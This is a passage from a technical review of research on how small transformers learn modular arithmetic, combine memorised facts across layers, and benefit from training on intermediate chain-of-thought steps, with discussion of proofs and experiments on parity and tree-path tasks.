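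He and colleagues tested both parts of the theory on their own two-layer networks, using a modulus of 23 and 512 neurons. When they started each neuron of a squaring network with a single frequency, the neuron kept that frequency, and its waves grew quickly once their phases had aligned. When they started with all frequencies present, the one that came to dominate had typically begun with a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment.

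They also tried networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The predictions held approximately, with a little leakage into multiples of the starting frequency. A further proposition predicts how this leakage fades, but the paper's observations contradict it on which layer receives the even multiples. When they trained a ReLU network from the usual random weights with AdamW, almost every feature of the ideal solution appeared. Each neuron had one frequency, the phases obeyed $2\phi=\psi$, and all 11 possible frequencies were present. This is good evidence that the solution isn't specific to squaring neurons, though these same patterns had originally motivated the theory.

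One experiment helps explain why the squaring network is a reasonable stand-in. Replacing the ReLU in a trained network with $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$, without retraining, left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with $x$ or $x^3$ reduced accuracy to about 4%, or chance. The solution depends on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does.

When they withheld a quarter of the number pairs and added weight decay, the network grokked. It first memorised the training pairs with a noisy version of the wave solution, then weight decay pruned the surplus frequencies. Nanda and colleagues saw a similar process in their transformer, but its weights shrank sharply as the test loss dropped. In this network, the weights were still growing during the main drop and shrank only in a slow final stage.

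None of these tests used a transformer. The neurons in Exoo and colleagues' model receive numbers that have passed through trained embeddings and an attention head, and no one has checked whether a neuron's final frequency in this model can be predicted from its starting weights.

### Addition first, then lookup

Exoo and colleagues tracked the combined circuit with their own progress measures. One is the accuracy of the isolated addition circuit. Others measure whether the = token attends to the right places in each layer, whether each letter's marker matches only itself, and whether a linear classifier can identify from a number's position which letter it belongs to.

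| Training steps | What changes | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 5,000 | The model learns to add plain numbers | The isolated addition circuit improves sharply; the classifier for letters reaches about 80% |
| From about 5,000 | The lookup forms, with a jump in accuracy between steps 5,300 and 5,400 | The classifier reaches 100%; the measures of routing level off between 80% and 99% |
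| About 14,500 to 16,000 | The model learns to handle letters in slots where it never saw them | Accuracy exceeds 99% on all test sets |

Two parts of the circuit changed together during the jump at step 5,300. Before the jump, the = token's first-layer attention went only to operands that were plain numbers, and the second layer barely distinguished one letter's marker from another's. A hundred steps later, the = token attended to both operands, and each marker clearly matched itself in the second layer.

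The late improvement came mostly from the letter b. The model had failed completely on two-letter sums with b as the second operand, because the = token attended too weakly to b in the first layer and so had no marker to match in the second layer. When the first-layer scores for b rose, the second-layer scores and the accuracy rose too. The paper is inconsistent about the cause, since its setup excludes b from the first slot but its analysis assumes b was withheld from the second.

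This detailed history comes from one training run. The appendix shows accuracies for a second run, which has the same two jumps at different times. In that run, the model had trouble with the letter k on the left instead of b on the right. Exoo and colleagues report that the attention patterns are the same in other runs, but they give the progress measures and the weight analysis only for the first. The later discussion of whether theory can predict the order in which circuits form includes other evidence on that order.

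### What one gradient step adds

The theorem describes what a single gradient step does to the second layer's key-query matrix when a model that can already add numbers is trained to add letters. Each training prompt assigns a value to one letter and contains a sum with that letter as the first operand and a number as the second.

At the start, the second layer attends from the = token to numbers and to the operand slots. A plain number in an operand slot attracts attention for both reasons, so in "b 17 + b 19 =" most of the attention can go to 19. If $\rho_1$ is the attention on 19 and $\rho_2$ is the much smaller attention on 17, the MLP gives the right answer, 36, a score of $2\rho_1\rho_2$, by the same calculation as in the five-number example. More attention to 17 raises that score, and the gradient pushes attention toward 17.

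The MLP also produces side scores of $\rho_1^2$ for 19+19 and $\rho_2^2$ for 17+17. These have no effect on average, since each is the right answer in only one of every $N$ prompts. The number 17 and its position also vary independently of the letter. What stays constant across prompts is that the assigned number and the = token carry the same marker. If $r_v$ is the marker for letter $v$ and $p_T$ is the position of the = token, the step produces

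$$W_1 = \tilde W_0 + \sum_v r_v\,(r_v + p_T)^\top + \text{error}$$

where $\tilde W_0$ is the starting matrix with its preference for the second operand adjusted. The sum is an associative memory that pairs each marker with itself. It gives an assigned number a score of 2 if its letter is the one in the sum, and 1 otherwise. The score of 1 comes from the $p_T$ term, which strengthens attention to every assigned number. That term is a side effect of the simplified data: when a prompt contains a single assignment, attending to any assigned number gives the right result.

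Exoo and colleagues looked for this memory in their circuit check. In the trained weights, the second-layer scores between letter markers are highest when both markers belong to the same letter.

The theorem matches the trained model only in the end result, because it assumes most of the circuit is already in place. It takes the addition MLP as given, which fits the order seen in training. It also takes the first layer as given, so the = token already holds the marker for b before the second layer learns to use it. In the trained model, the = token wasn't yet attending to letter operands in the first layer when the jump began, and both layers changed within the same hundred steps. The theorem doesn't cover how the two layers interact during training.

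The model also lies outside the range where the theorem guarantees much. With $V$ letters, prompts of length $T$ and an output scale $\lambda$, the error is of order

$$V\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{T} + T\lambda\right)$$

so both $N$ and $T$ have to be much larger than $V$. The experiment had 12 letters and prompts of 16 tokens. With $N=59$, the first two terms alone come to about 0.95, nearly as large as the entries of 1 in the memory itself. The bound may be loose, but Exoo and colleagues don't report running the simplified model, which would show how large the error really is.

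## How do models learn to combine memorised facts?

The model of Exoo and colleagues read its numbers from the prompt, but language models also have to combine facts stored in their weights during training. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that Alice's son is Bob and Bob's wife is Carol. A model that has memorised both facts should be able to name the wife of Alice's son in one pass through its layers, without writing "Bob" first. Bob is the bridge, the entity that links the two facts.

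Small transformers often can't combine memorised facts even when they recall each one perfectly. Most of the experiments below train them from scratch on invented facts, so the researchers know exactly which facts and combinations each model was trained on.

### Why a stored fact can be out of reach

Attention heads in any layer can read a fact that is in the prompt, but a memorised fact is available only in the layers that store it.

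Suppose a model stores the fact that Bob's wife is Carol in layer 2 and the fact that Alice's son is Bob in layer 3. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" contains Bob's name, so layer 2 can retrieve Carol. In "Who is the wife of Alice's son?", Bob appears in the residual stream only after layer 3, when layer 2 has already run. The model therefore needs a second copy of the fact about Bob's wife in layer 4 or later. Training on the single fact does not require that copy, because layer 2 already gives the right answer.

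Fu and colleagues call this depth-local storage and trace the idea to two papers from 2024, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* and *Hopping Too Late*. It is a hypothesis about where training puts facts. If it is right, a fact that the model has only seen on its own should work as the first hop of a question but fail as the second. A model that can go through the same layers twice should also do better.

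### Facts that combine late and facts that never combine

The experiments in *Grokked Transformers* used a random graph of entities and relations, a design that Venuto and Venuto (2026) describe and reuse in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. The training data include each fact on its own, plus two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts (the "practised" facts). The other 5% are the "isolated" facts. Each test question is a new combination of facts from one of these two groups.

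The models first memorised the training questions. Much later, they began to answer new combinations of facts they had practised combining. This delayed improvement is an example of grokking, which also occurs in modular addition. The models never learned to combine facts they had seen only in isolation.

The trained models had a two-stage circuit. Lower layers retrieved the bridge, and upper layers used it to retrieve the answer. According to Pan and colleagues, this circuit gradually replaced one that had memorised the questions, and the change came sooner when the training data had more two-hop questions per fact. A plausible reason is that the two-stage circuit stores less. It needs at most two copies of each fact, whereas memorising stores an answer for every question. In the version of the task that Venuto and Venuto mainly used, there are 4,000 facts (200 entities with 20 relations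 each) and 12.6 two-hop training questions per fact. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and the difference in storage grows with the number of questions.

This would also explain why models fail to combine facts that appeared only in isolation during training. No training question required those facts in the upper layers, so training didn't push the model to store them there.

A later study by Jiaran Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the two hops separately. Venuto and Venuto report that an isolated fact could serve as the first hop of a new question, but a fact worked as the second hop only if the model had seen it in that role. Depth-local storage predicts this asymmetry. According to Pan and colleagues, the models in the same study first memorised the training questions, then generalised to new combinations of practised facts, and later to questions that mixed practised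 and isolated facts. As the models generalised, questions with the same bridge came to have similar activations in the middle layers, forming clusters.

These results describe how the circuit develops, but no proof predicted when it would. Experiments that changed the training data or the architecture give stronger evidence about storage.

### Giving isolated facts practice in the second role

Venuto and Venuto changed only the data. A two-hop question consists of an entity followed by two relations, so the relation for the second hop is the third token. In a single fact, the relation is the second token. Venuto and Venuto therefore also showed the model each fact with a filler token in front, which moved the relation to the third position. Isolated facts still never appeared in a two-hop training question.

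With this change, an eight-layer GPT-2-style model eventually learned to combine isolated facts completely, again long after it had fitted the training data. The same model without the extra format stayed near zero. Further runs removed parts of the treatment:

| Facts shown in the extra format | Two-hop training questions | Combining isolated facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Near zero |
| All | Yes | Complete, but late |
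| Isolated facts only | Yes | Fails |
| All practised facts, some isolated facts | Yes | Partial |
| All | No | Fails |

The third row shows that moving an isolated fact to the right position isn't enough. That fits the storage hypothesis, since the model could still answer from its lower layers. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the two groups of facts. The model already has to use practised facts in the second stage of its circuit, and if it handles the extra format with the same stage, isolated facts in that format may be stored there too. They infer this from accuracy. A direct test would be to look for the isolated facts in the upper layers before and after the change in data.

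Partial exposure gave no generalisation on the larger, original version of the task, so the amount of practice an isolated fact needs may depend on the size of the graph.

### Going through the same layers twice

A looped transformer runs its block of layers more than once, feeding the output back in as input. In the example above, the first pass could retrieve Bob and the second could use layer 2 to find his wife. *Grokked Transformers* had already found that sharing weights between layers helped models combine isolated facts.

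Fu and colleagues tested how well this works on two graphs with no entities in common, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. They trained a model on all 10,000 facts and on 10,000 two-hop questions from only one of the graphs. The other graph's facts never appeared in a two-hop training question, which makes the test harder than holding out 5% of one graph.

After 3,000 epochs, a looped transformer with two passes had fitted all its training data. It correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the practised graph and 8.3% about the isolated one. When stopped after one pass, the model still recalled all the individual facts but correctly answered only 8.8% of the two-hop training questions. The second pass was therefore combining the facts, but it often failed to do so on new questions.

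When Fu and colleagues applied the readout after the first pass, the correct bridge had a probability of essentially 1 on both graphs. However, the vector encoding the bridge had a cosine similarity to the bridge's embedding of only 0.33 on the practised graph and 0.27 on the isolated graph. The model had learned single facts from clean embeddings, but the second pass had to look them up from a rather different vector.

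They tested this explanation by changing the vector between the passes, without retraining. Let $h$ be the vector at the bridge's position and $w$ the normalised embedding of the most probable token there. They replaced $h$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\, w$$

Accuracy on the isolated graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and accuracy on both graphs approached 100% with $\alpha$ at about 0.5. This is strong evidence that the looped model had the facts it needed and failed because of the form in which it passed on the bridge.

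DiscoLoop builds the correction into the architecture by adding a decoded embedding to the hidden state after each pass. It reached near-perfect accuracy on the artificial tasks with far fewer training steps. In ordinary language-model pretraining, it also had lower loss and better benchmark results than other looped transformers, but this doesn't show that better composition of facts was the cause.

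### The identity bridge

Ordinary transformers may have a similar mismatch. Bob, the bridge between the two facts, is an output in the fact about Alice and an input in the fact about his wife. Nothing in the training data indicates that the two are the same person. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, demonstrated the problem in a GPT-2 model. They replaced the bridge in a second question with the activation from which the model had predicted the bridge, and the model failed to find the answer.

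One remedy, called the identity bridge, is to add training examples in which a bridge entity is both the input and the target, so that Bob maps to Bob. A GPT-2 model trained on these examples and the single facts learned to answer two-hop questions without seeing any during training.

To explain why, Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer with uniform attention. Its scores for an input $x_1,\dots,x_s$ are

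$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{s} E_{x_t}\Big) W_{\text{proj}}$$

where $E_{x_t}$ is a token's embedding. Each token contributes a fixed row of scores from the matrix $W = E\,W_{\text{proj}}$, and the model adds the rows. It can't retrieve Bob and then look up his wife, because it has no second step. It can answer the question only if Alice's row already gives a high score to Carol.

A simplified calculation shows where that score could come from. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be Alice, Bob and Carol, and look only at the scores that $a$ and $b$ give to $b$ and $c$:

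$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a\to b & a\to c\\ b\to b & b\to c\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two facts require high scores in the top left and bottom right, and the identity example requires one in the bottom left. No training example determines $x$. But gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, and for a product of two matrices this amounts to a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. For $x \le 1$, the nuclear norm of $M$ is $\sqrt{4+(1-x)^2}$. It falls from 2.24 at $x=0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x=1$, where Alice's row equals Bob's. The solution that fits the training data with the smallest nuclear norm therefore includes a direct link from Alice to Carol, even though no training example contains that link.

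Without the identity example, the bottom-left score is also free. The weight penalty is then 2 whether both free scores are 0 or both are 1, so a preference for small weights no longer favours the link.

Lin and colleagues prove that this preference is enough for two-hop generalisation in the one-layer model when there is a single relation for each hop. The proof concerns the limit of long training and relies on a general convergence result that guarantees only a stationary point of the weight-minimisation problem, which may not be the minimum.

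The trained one-layer model agreed with the theory. Its subject rows had the extra peak at the right answer, and the peak was missing without identity examples. A standard GPT-2 model produced a similar pattern of scores, but this is weaker evidence than a circuit check.

Lin and colleagues also ran a more informative behavioural check, in which they varied the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, so that each subject led to as many as nine answers. The additive model should struggle as relations are added. It can store all nine answers in the subject's row, but it has no term for a particular pair of subject and relation, and the same answers occur under every relation. Its accuracy did fall as the number of relations grew, and so did that of standard GPT-2. The accuracy of 12-layer models in the styles of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma also fell, from nearly perfect with one relation.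 GPT-2 has enough layers for two lookups, but it behaved as though it relied on the same direct association as the additive model.

Venuto and Venuto tried the identity bridge on their graph with 20 relations, also without two-hop training questions. The model did not generalise, which fits the decline that Lin and colleagues observed. The identity bridge and the extra fact format therefore seem to work differently. The identity bridge creates a direct link from subject to answer, while the extra fact format extends a circuit the model has learned from two-hop questions.

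Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, arrive at the identity bridge through a theory of analogy. Their model learns that a pika and a finch both have feathers and that a pika is a bird, then infers that a finch is a bird. They prove that joint training gives the two animals nearly parallel internal vectors, so whatever the model learns about one transfers to the other. Two-hop reasoning is a special case. The model learns that Alice leads to Bob and, from the identity example, that Bob leads to Bob. Alice and Bob therefore share a property, so Bob's link to Carol transfers to Alice.

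Unlike the proof by Lin and colleagues, this proof includes trainable attention and holds after a finite number of steps. But it assumes that the attention layer and the layer above it are trained separately, and that the embeddings are orthonormal. The theorem on joint training also requires the similarity examples to be much more frequent than the other examples, although Xu and colleagues saw the effect in experiments with equal frequencies.

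The theory also predicts that the transfer works if the model learns the similarity before the further property, but not in the reverse order, because the model then attaches the property to one entity before the two vectors are aligned. Xu and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree qualitatively with this prediction. For two-hop facts, this implies that identity examples should come before or together with the facts about the bridge.

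With many relations, Lin and colleagues also found that GPT-2 kept more of its accuracy if it started from smaller weights, and that weight decay could also help. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using arithmetic operations instead of facts. Four tokens stood for operations such as adding 5 or subtracting 2, and training covered 14 of the 16 ordered pairs. Small initial weights and strong weight decay made models much better at the two missing pairs. This supports the general idea that favouring simple solutions helps composition, though it doesn't test the calculation above.

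### How much data two hops need

All these experiments teach single facts directly. A model may instead see only two-hop questions and their answers, and never the bridge. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) estimated how many such examples the model needs. A later version of the paper, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), turns this estimate into a theorem.

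Suppose "Alice's son" and "Dora's brother" both refer to Bob. In the training data, questions about the wife or employer of Alice's son have the same answers as those about Dora's brother. A learner could conclude that the two phrases are interchangeable. If it has also seen the birthplace of Alice's son, it can give the birthplace of Dora's brother, even if no training example mentions Bob.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally $k$-equivalent if they give the same answer in at least $k$ shared contexts and never give different ones. A dataset's coverage is the set of inputs reachable from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments. The coverage principle is that the data don't determine a learner's answers outside the coverage if the learner generalises only through such swaps.

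The amount of data follows from a counting argument. Let each question consist of three tokens from a set of $n$, with the answer

$$t = f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big)$$

The training set contains $N$ of the $n^3$ possible questions, chosen at random. We assume that exactly $n$ of the $n^2$ pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ lead to each of the $n$ possible bridges. To generalise fully, the learner has to discover that all $n$ pairs with the same bridge are equivalent.

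Take two of these pairs and a particular third token. The probability that the training set contains both resulting questions is about $(N/n^3)^2$. With $n$ possible third tokens, the expected number of shared contexts is

$$\mu = n\left(\frac{N}{n^3}\right)^2 = \frac{N^2}{n^5}$$

When $\mu$ is small, the probability of at least $k$ shared contexts is about $\mu^k/k!$. Now draw a graph in which the $n$ pairs are points and a line joins any two that share at least $k$ contexts. The learner can follow chains of equivalences, so the lines only have to connect all the points. A random graph becomes connected when the probability of a line reaches about $\ln n/n$. Setting $\mu^k/k!$ equal to this and ignoring logarithms gives

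$$N \approx n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}$$

The amount of training data required grows as a power of the number of tokens, $n$. The exponent is 2 when the learner needs one shared context, 2.25 when it needs two, and approaches 2.5 as the number needed, $k$, grows. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the necessary data by between 4 and 5.7. The growth can't be slower than quadratic because there are $n^2$ pairs and the learner knows nothing about a pair it has never seen.

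The calculation treats the lines as independent, which is only approximately true. The later theorem establishes the same exponent up to logarithmic factors, including a matching lower bound for $k \ge 2$. But the theorem assumes that the learner generalises in this way and does not cover gradient descent, so experiments are needed to test whether transformers behave like that learner.

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on random functions $f_1$ and $f_2$, which have no regularities, such as commutativity, that a model could exploit. With 50 tokens, 5,000 examples were enough to cover every test question built from familiar parts at $k=1$. Yet a model trained on 10,000 examples still struggled with questions that had little supporting evidence. The more shared contexts supported a question, the sooner the model learned to answer it. Accuracy on questions outside the coverage stayed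 at chance, 1 in 50, through 50,000 epochs.

In the lower layers, the activations for pairs with the same bridge formed clusters, which were tighter when the evidence was stronger. Patching showed that the model's answers depended on these activations. The clusters didn't necessarily resemble the embedding of the bridge token, so applying the readout to a middle layer could fail to reveal the bridge.

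To measure the exponent, Chang and colleagues looked for the smallest training set with which a model reached 99% accuracy on familiar parts within 100 epochs of fitting its training data. They varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200 and repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks. *The Coverage Principle* gives these exponents:

| Parameters | Two hops | Two parallel lookups, then a third | Three hops |
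|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

The theory applies only to the first task, where all three exponents lie between 2 and 2.5. Using about 20 times more parameters didn't reduce the exponent. The exponent for a small Mamba model, which is not a transformer, also fell within the predicted range. On the task with parallel lookups, the exponent did fall as the models grew, from 2.47 to 2.17, so the claim that size makes no difference is less well supported there.

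This is a good behavioural check on ordinary models with all their weights trainable, but it doesn't test the formula very precisely. The theory doesn't determine which $k$ applies to a transformer, so any exponent in the range would have agreed with it. Chang and colleagues also verified only that 75% of each measured dataset size was too small. An error of that size at one end of a fourfold range of token numbers could change the exponent by about 0.2.

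The measured law also depends on the limit of 100 epochs. With 10,000 examples, accuracy kept rising through tens of thousands of epochs, much as in the grokking experiments. The law therefore gives the amount of data a model needs to generalise fairly quickly, and it might need less with much longer training.

The principle also predicts that models will do worse on tasks where one token acts in two places. Suppose $x_2$ helps determine the bridge and also enters the second function directly. Two pairs with the same bridge are then interchangeable only if they also have the same $x_2$. GPT-2 did much worse on this task, even when it trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible questions. After 36,000 epochs one model reached 96% accuracy, but its activations formed a separate cluster for each combination of bridge and $x_2$, with no common representation of the bridge. High accuracy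 on a two-hop task therefore doesn't imply that a model has a single internal state for the intermediate result.

The looped models combined facts that had appeared only in isolation during training. Their success outside the coverage doesn't refute the principle, because Chang and colleagues allow for other mechanisms, such as using one operation at both hops, which is what a looped transformer does. An experiment could, however, refute the predicted growth in the data needed when a task leaves no other way to generalise.

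### Two hops in pretrained language models

Nobody controls which facts, or combinations of facts, appear in the text that language models learn from, so researchers mostly study the finished model. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that the layers divided the work as they did in the small transformers. As Pan and colleagues describe it, early layers identified the bridge and later layers used it to find the answer. Many failures occurred because the model identified the bridge too late.

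Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the rest of the model, which gave the bridge another chance to reach the layers that store the second fact. According to Venuto and Venuto, this corrected up to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong. In those cases the model already had enough knowledge to answer but lacked the bridge at the right depth. This result is the best evidence that depth-local storage affects real language models, though it doesn't show how training distributed the facts among the layers.

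Making a model larger doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Venuto and Venuto cite work in which signs of the first hop became stronger as models grew, while performance on the second hop hardly changed. Chang and colleagues point out that their data law implies a similar pattern, since extra parameters don't supply the missing combinations. But language models also see many facts stated directly and in several roles, so the task Chang and colleagues used may not represent language model training well.

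Some failures have other causes. Pan and colleagues describe one study in which the model found both the bridge and the answer, but scored the bridge too highly and output it instead of the answer. The researchers added a mechanism that let lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other positions, and accuracy improved substantially.

A correct answer can also come from a shortcut that skips the bridge. Pan and colleagues report that models built an internal representation of the bridge when they composed the facts, but not when they took a shortcut. Lin and colleagues found direct associations from subject to answer whenever their fine-tuned language models gave correct two-hop answers. They also cite a 2026 study in which the answer became readable in earlier layers than the bridge, the reverse of the order in a two-stage circuit. Readability is weak evidence about the order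 of computation, but the result makes it harder to assume that every correct answer follows the route Biran and colleagues describe.

The experiments by Lin and colleagues come closest to connecting a trained language model with a theory of training, because their proof predicts the direct association. But the experiments don't show that pretraining creates this association for the reason given in the proof. The pretraining text may state the combined fact, and the model could have memorised it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test facts whose combinations are known to be absent from the training data.

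Pretraining data may also contain too few combinations to produce the two-stage circuit. According to Pan and colleagues, one study found that the ratio of combined facts to single facts in natural text is often too low for grokking, and that adding synthetic combinations can raise it above the threshold. Another study found that during large-scale pretraining, the shift from memorisation to generalisation happened at different times for different groups of data. If two-hop reasoning develops like this, a model could compose facts about one subject while still failing on another, and its average accuracy would rise smoothly even if each change were abrupt.

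## What changes when intermediate steps are trained?

A model that can't get from Alice to her son's wife in one pass can first write the son's name, "Bob". Once this bridge is a token in the text, every layer can read it, and finding Bob's wife is an ordinary one-hop question. Writing out intermediate results before the answer is called chain of thought. Training on such text also changes what the model has to learn, because the loss has a target for each intermediate result as well as for the answer.

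### The parity of four bits

Suppose a learner sees strings of 16 bits and must predict the parity of four of them, without being told which four. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, parity is a product, say $y = x_2x_5x_{11}x_{14}$. Flipping any one of these bits flips the answer, so finding only three of them doesn't improve the learner's predictions, and it has to pick the right set from 1,820 possible sets of four.

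Suppose the learner is also trained on two intermediate targets, $u = x_2x_5$ and $v = x_{11}x_{14}$, so that $y = uv$. Each of the three targets is then a product of two earlier values. There are 120 candidate pairs for $u$, 136 for $v$ (since a pair can now include $u$) and 153 for $y$, or 409 in total. The learner can also test each pair separately by averaging its product with the target. For $u$, this average is exactly 1 for the pair $x_2x_5$ and, over many examples, close to 0 for any other pair of bits.

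The gap widens quickly as the problem grows. With 32 secret bits among 64, there are about $1.8\times10^{18}$ possible sets, but training on 31 two-bit intermediate targets leaves fewer than 136,000 pairs to test. Shorter compositions in the training data can help in a similar way, as they did when Wang and colleagues trained a standard transformer on compositions of length four.

Wies and colleagues proved in 2023 that recurrent networks can learn parity from intermediate targets. The first such proofs for transformers are in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) and *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

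### One gradient step for every parity

Kim and Suzuki split the parity of $k$ secret bits into a tree of two-bit parities, as above. Attention in their one-layer transformer depends only on position. A fixed function then turns the average of two values into their product. +1 and −1 average to 0, which the function maps to −1. Two equal values average to +1 or −1, and it maps both to +1. Training only has to find which two positions each step should attend to.

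Training uses teacher forcing, so the model receives the correct earlier results instead of its own. Attention starts out uniform, so each step averages all the earlier values. Near zero, the fixed function behaves like a square, so applying it to this average produces the products of all pairs. The right pair always multiplies to the target, so its two positions get a gradient of order $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the number of input bits, and every other position gets a smaller one. With about $d^{2+\epsilon}$ examples, for any fixed $\epsilon>0$, a single large gradient step learns all $k-1$ parities.

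Without teacher forcing, an untrained early step passes useless values to the later ones. Kim and Suzuki prove that $\log_2 k$ gradient steps, one for each level of the tree, still suffice when they round the weights to whole numbers and add a filter that blanks a step's output until the steps below it are informative.

The comparison with training on the answer alone is less direct, because the lower bound for that case counts gradient evaluations, not examples. It shows that learning takes more than roughly $d^{\epsilon/4}$ evaluations when there are about $d^{11+\epsilon}$ examples and the gradients contain small, adversarially chosen errors. For 64 bits, $d^{11}$ is already four times the number of distinct inputs, so the bound has little bearing on practical sizes. It also applies only to learners that use averaged gradients. Gaussian elimination, which compares the examples with one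 another, can solve parity from about $d$ of them.

Kim and Suzuki's experiments support their theory on the one-layer model it describes. They trained the model on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with up to 32 secret bits and much smaller training steps than the theorem uses. When trained on the answer alone, the model never did better than always outputting 0. With intermediate targets but no teacher forcing, it learned some of the intermediate steps but not the answer. It solved the task with either teacher forcing or the filter, and with the filter the loss fell in stages, as in the proof.

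### Exponentially many examples or about one per bit

Wen and colleagues directly compare how many training examples are needed. Each step in their chain adds one secret bit to a running parity. If the input is 1 0 1 1 0 1 and the secret positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6, the written steps are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Given the current parity, the next one depends on only one more input bit, so that bit alone is correlated with the target.

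The simplified one-layer transformer can express the parity function without intermediate steps, but the steps help it learn the function. Trained on answers alone, with limited memory and a constant number of passes through the data, it needs at least $2^{\Omega(k)}$ examples, which is exponential in $k$. With the steps, about $d$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof of the second result divides training into three phases. The feedforward layer first learns the correlation between each step and its secret bit. This gives the attention layer a signal to concentrate on that bit. The feedforward layer then learns to combine the bit with the running parity. By the end of training, each step puts almost all its attention on one input position.

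The theorems assume that $k$ lies between $d/\log^5 d$ and $d/\log^4 d$, leaving aside a small correction. For the 20- to 100-bit inputs used in the experiments, this range contains no whole number. The experiments therefore test whether the conclusions hold far outside the conditions the theorems assume.

Wen and colleagues trained standard GPT-2-style models on 30-bit inputs, using fresh examples throughout. Without intermediate steps, the number of examples needed grew exponentially as the number of secret bits, $k$, went from 1 to 4. With 100-bit inputs and no steps, a one-layer model needed more than the 10 million examples allowed once $k$ reached 4. With the steps, the same model learned every case from 20 to 100 secret bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to $k$.

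The attention pattern in a trained model also matches the result. In a one-layer model trained on a task with 20 secret bits, each written step attended mainly to the predicted bit. Wen and colleagues found that attention became concentrated when accuracy jumped, but this isn't enough to distinguish the three phases.

The exponential gap depends on how often the model sees each example. Most models trained on the same 10,000 examples for 1,000 epochs learned the parity of six bits out of 20 without intermediate steps. With steps, five epochs were enough. One model that succeeded with 50,000 repeated examples failed with a million, so repetition seems to help in a way the lower bound doesn't address.

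Wen and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen2-7B, a pretrained language model, on school mathematics problems. Attention was more concentrated when the text included worked solutions, and even more so in a version of the model trained further on mathematics. This fits their account, but a worked solution differs from an answer alone in many other ways.

### The circuit found by inspection

A few months before these proofs appeared, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found a similar attention pattern in trained models, which were ordinary two-layer transformers with one head per layer. In each task, the model had to update a state with each new input, such as the running parity of a whole string, and the training text contained every state.

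The inputs varied in length from 1 to 32, which made the next bit harder to locate. Suppose the input has five bits and position 6 holds an end-of-input marker. Position 8 then holds the second state, and computing the third state requires the third bit. In the first layer, an attention head attends to the marker and copies its position. The first MLP computes $8-6+1=3$, the second layer's head attends to position 3, and the second MLP combines the bit with the current state. Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head.

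Both layers showed the attention predicted by a circuit written down beforehand, and the attention maps hardly changed when the bits did. In another experiment, a model trained to copy strings reached 100% accuracy on parity after only its second MLP was retrained. This shows that the attention circuit it had learned for copying could also be used for parity.

The second layer performs the kind of retrieval that Wen and colleagues predict. But in their setup, every input has the same length, so each step can always attend to the same position and one layer is enough. The iteration head must first compute which position to attend to, which makes the retrieval itself a composed function. Neither parity proof explains how the part of the circuit that computes this position forms.

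### A path through a tree

The same question arises when the next step depends on content instead of position. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) return to the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues, whose six-layer model traced the path from the goal to the root internally. Yang and colleagues ask whether a one-layer transformer can learn to write out that path instead.

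Suppose the root R has children A and B, A has children C and D, and the goal is C. Each edge occupies one position, whose vector holds the parent in its first half and the child in its second. To climb from C to the root, the model compares the current node with the child half of every edge. C matches the edge from A to C, so the head copies that edge, and A becomes the current node at the next step. A then matches the edge from R to A, and the climb reaches the root.

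One attention head can do all of this. In the construction, a matching node gets an attention score of $\alpha$ and every other node gets 0. With $\alpha=5$, the correct edge in this small tree gets 96.7% of the attention in the first step. The model feeds its output vector back in without rounding it to the nearest token, so the path becomes exact only as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

In the forward task, the model must output the path from the root to the goal, which again requires the climb first. The model learns to write the climb and then reverse it, giving C, A, R, A, C. Node A appears twice, followed first by its parent R and then by its child C, so the model's choice of next node must depend on whether it has already reached the root.

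This is why the construction has a second head. One head finds the next node for the current stage, while the other tracks the stage and triggers the switch at the root. On the way down, the model can use the path it has just written, which contains the right child of A but not D.

Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to these constructions when the training data contain the intermediate nodes, and that the trained model also solves unseen trees. The proof for the forward task shows the two heads taking on separate roles over several phases of training. This goes beyond the parity proofs, in which a single head always does the same job. The assumptions are again strong. In the backward task, the embeddings are linearly independent, and gradient descent trains only the block of the key-query matrix that compares current nodes with children.

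The circuit that Brinkmann and colleagues found can't be used to check this theorem, because their model had no written climb in its context. The two results show how written steps can replace layers, because each edge of the climb took one layer in their model and takes one generated step here. To check the theorem against a circuit, one could train an ordinary transformer on the two-stage text and test whether disabling one head prevents the switch at the root while leaving the climb intact.

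### Predicting more than the next token

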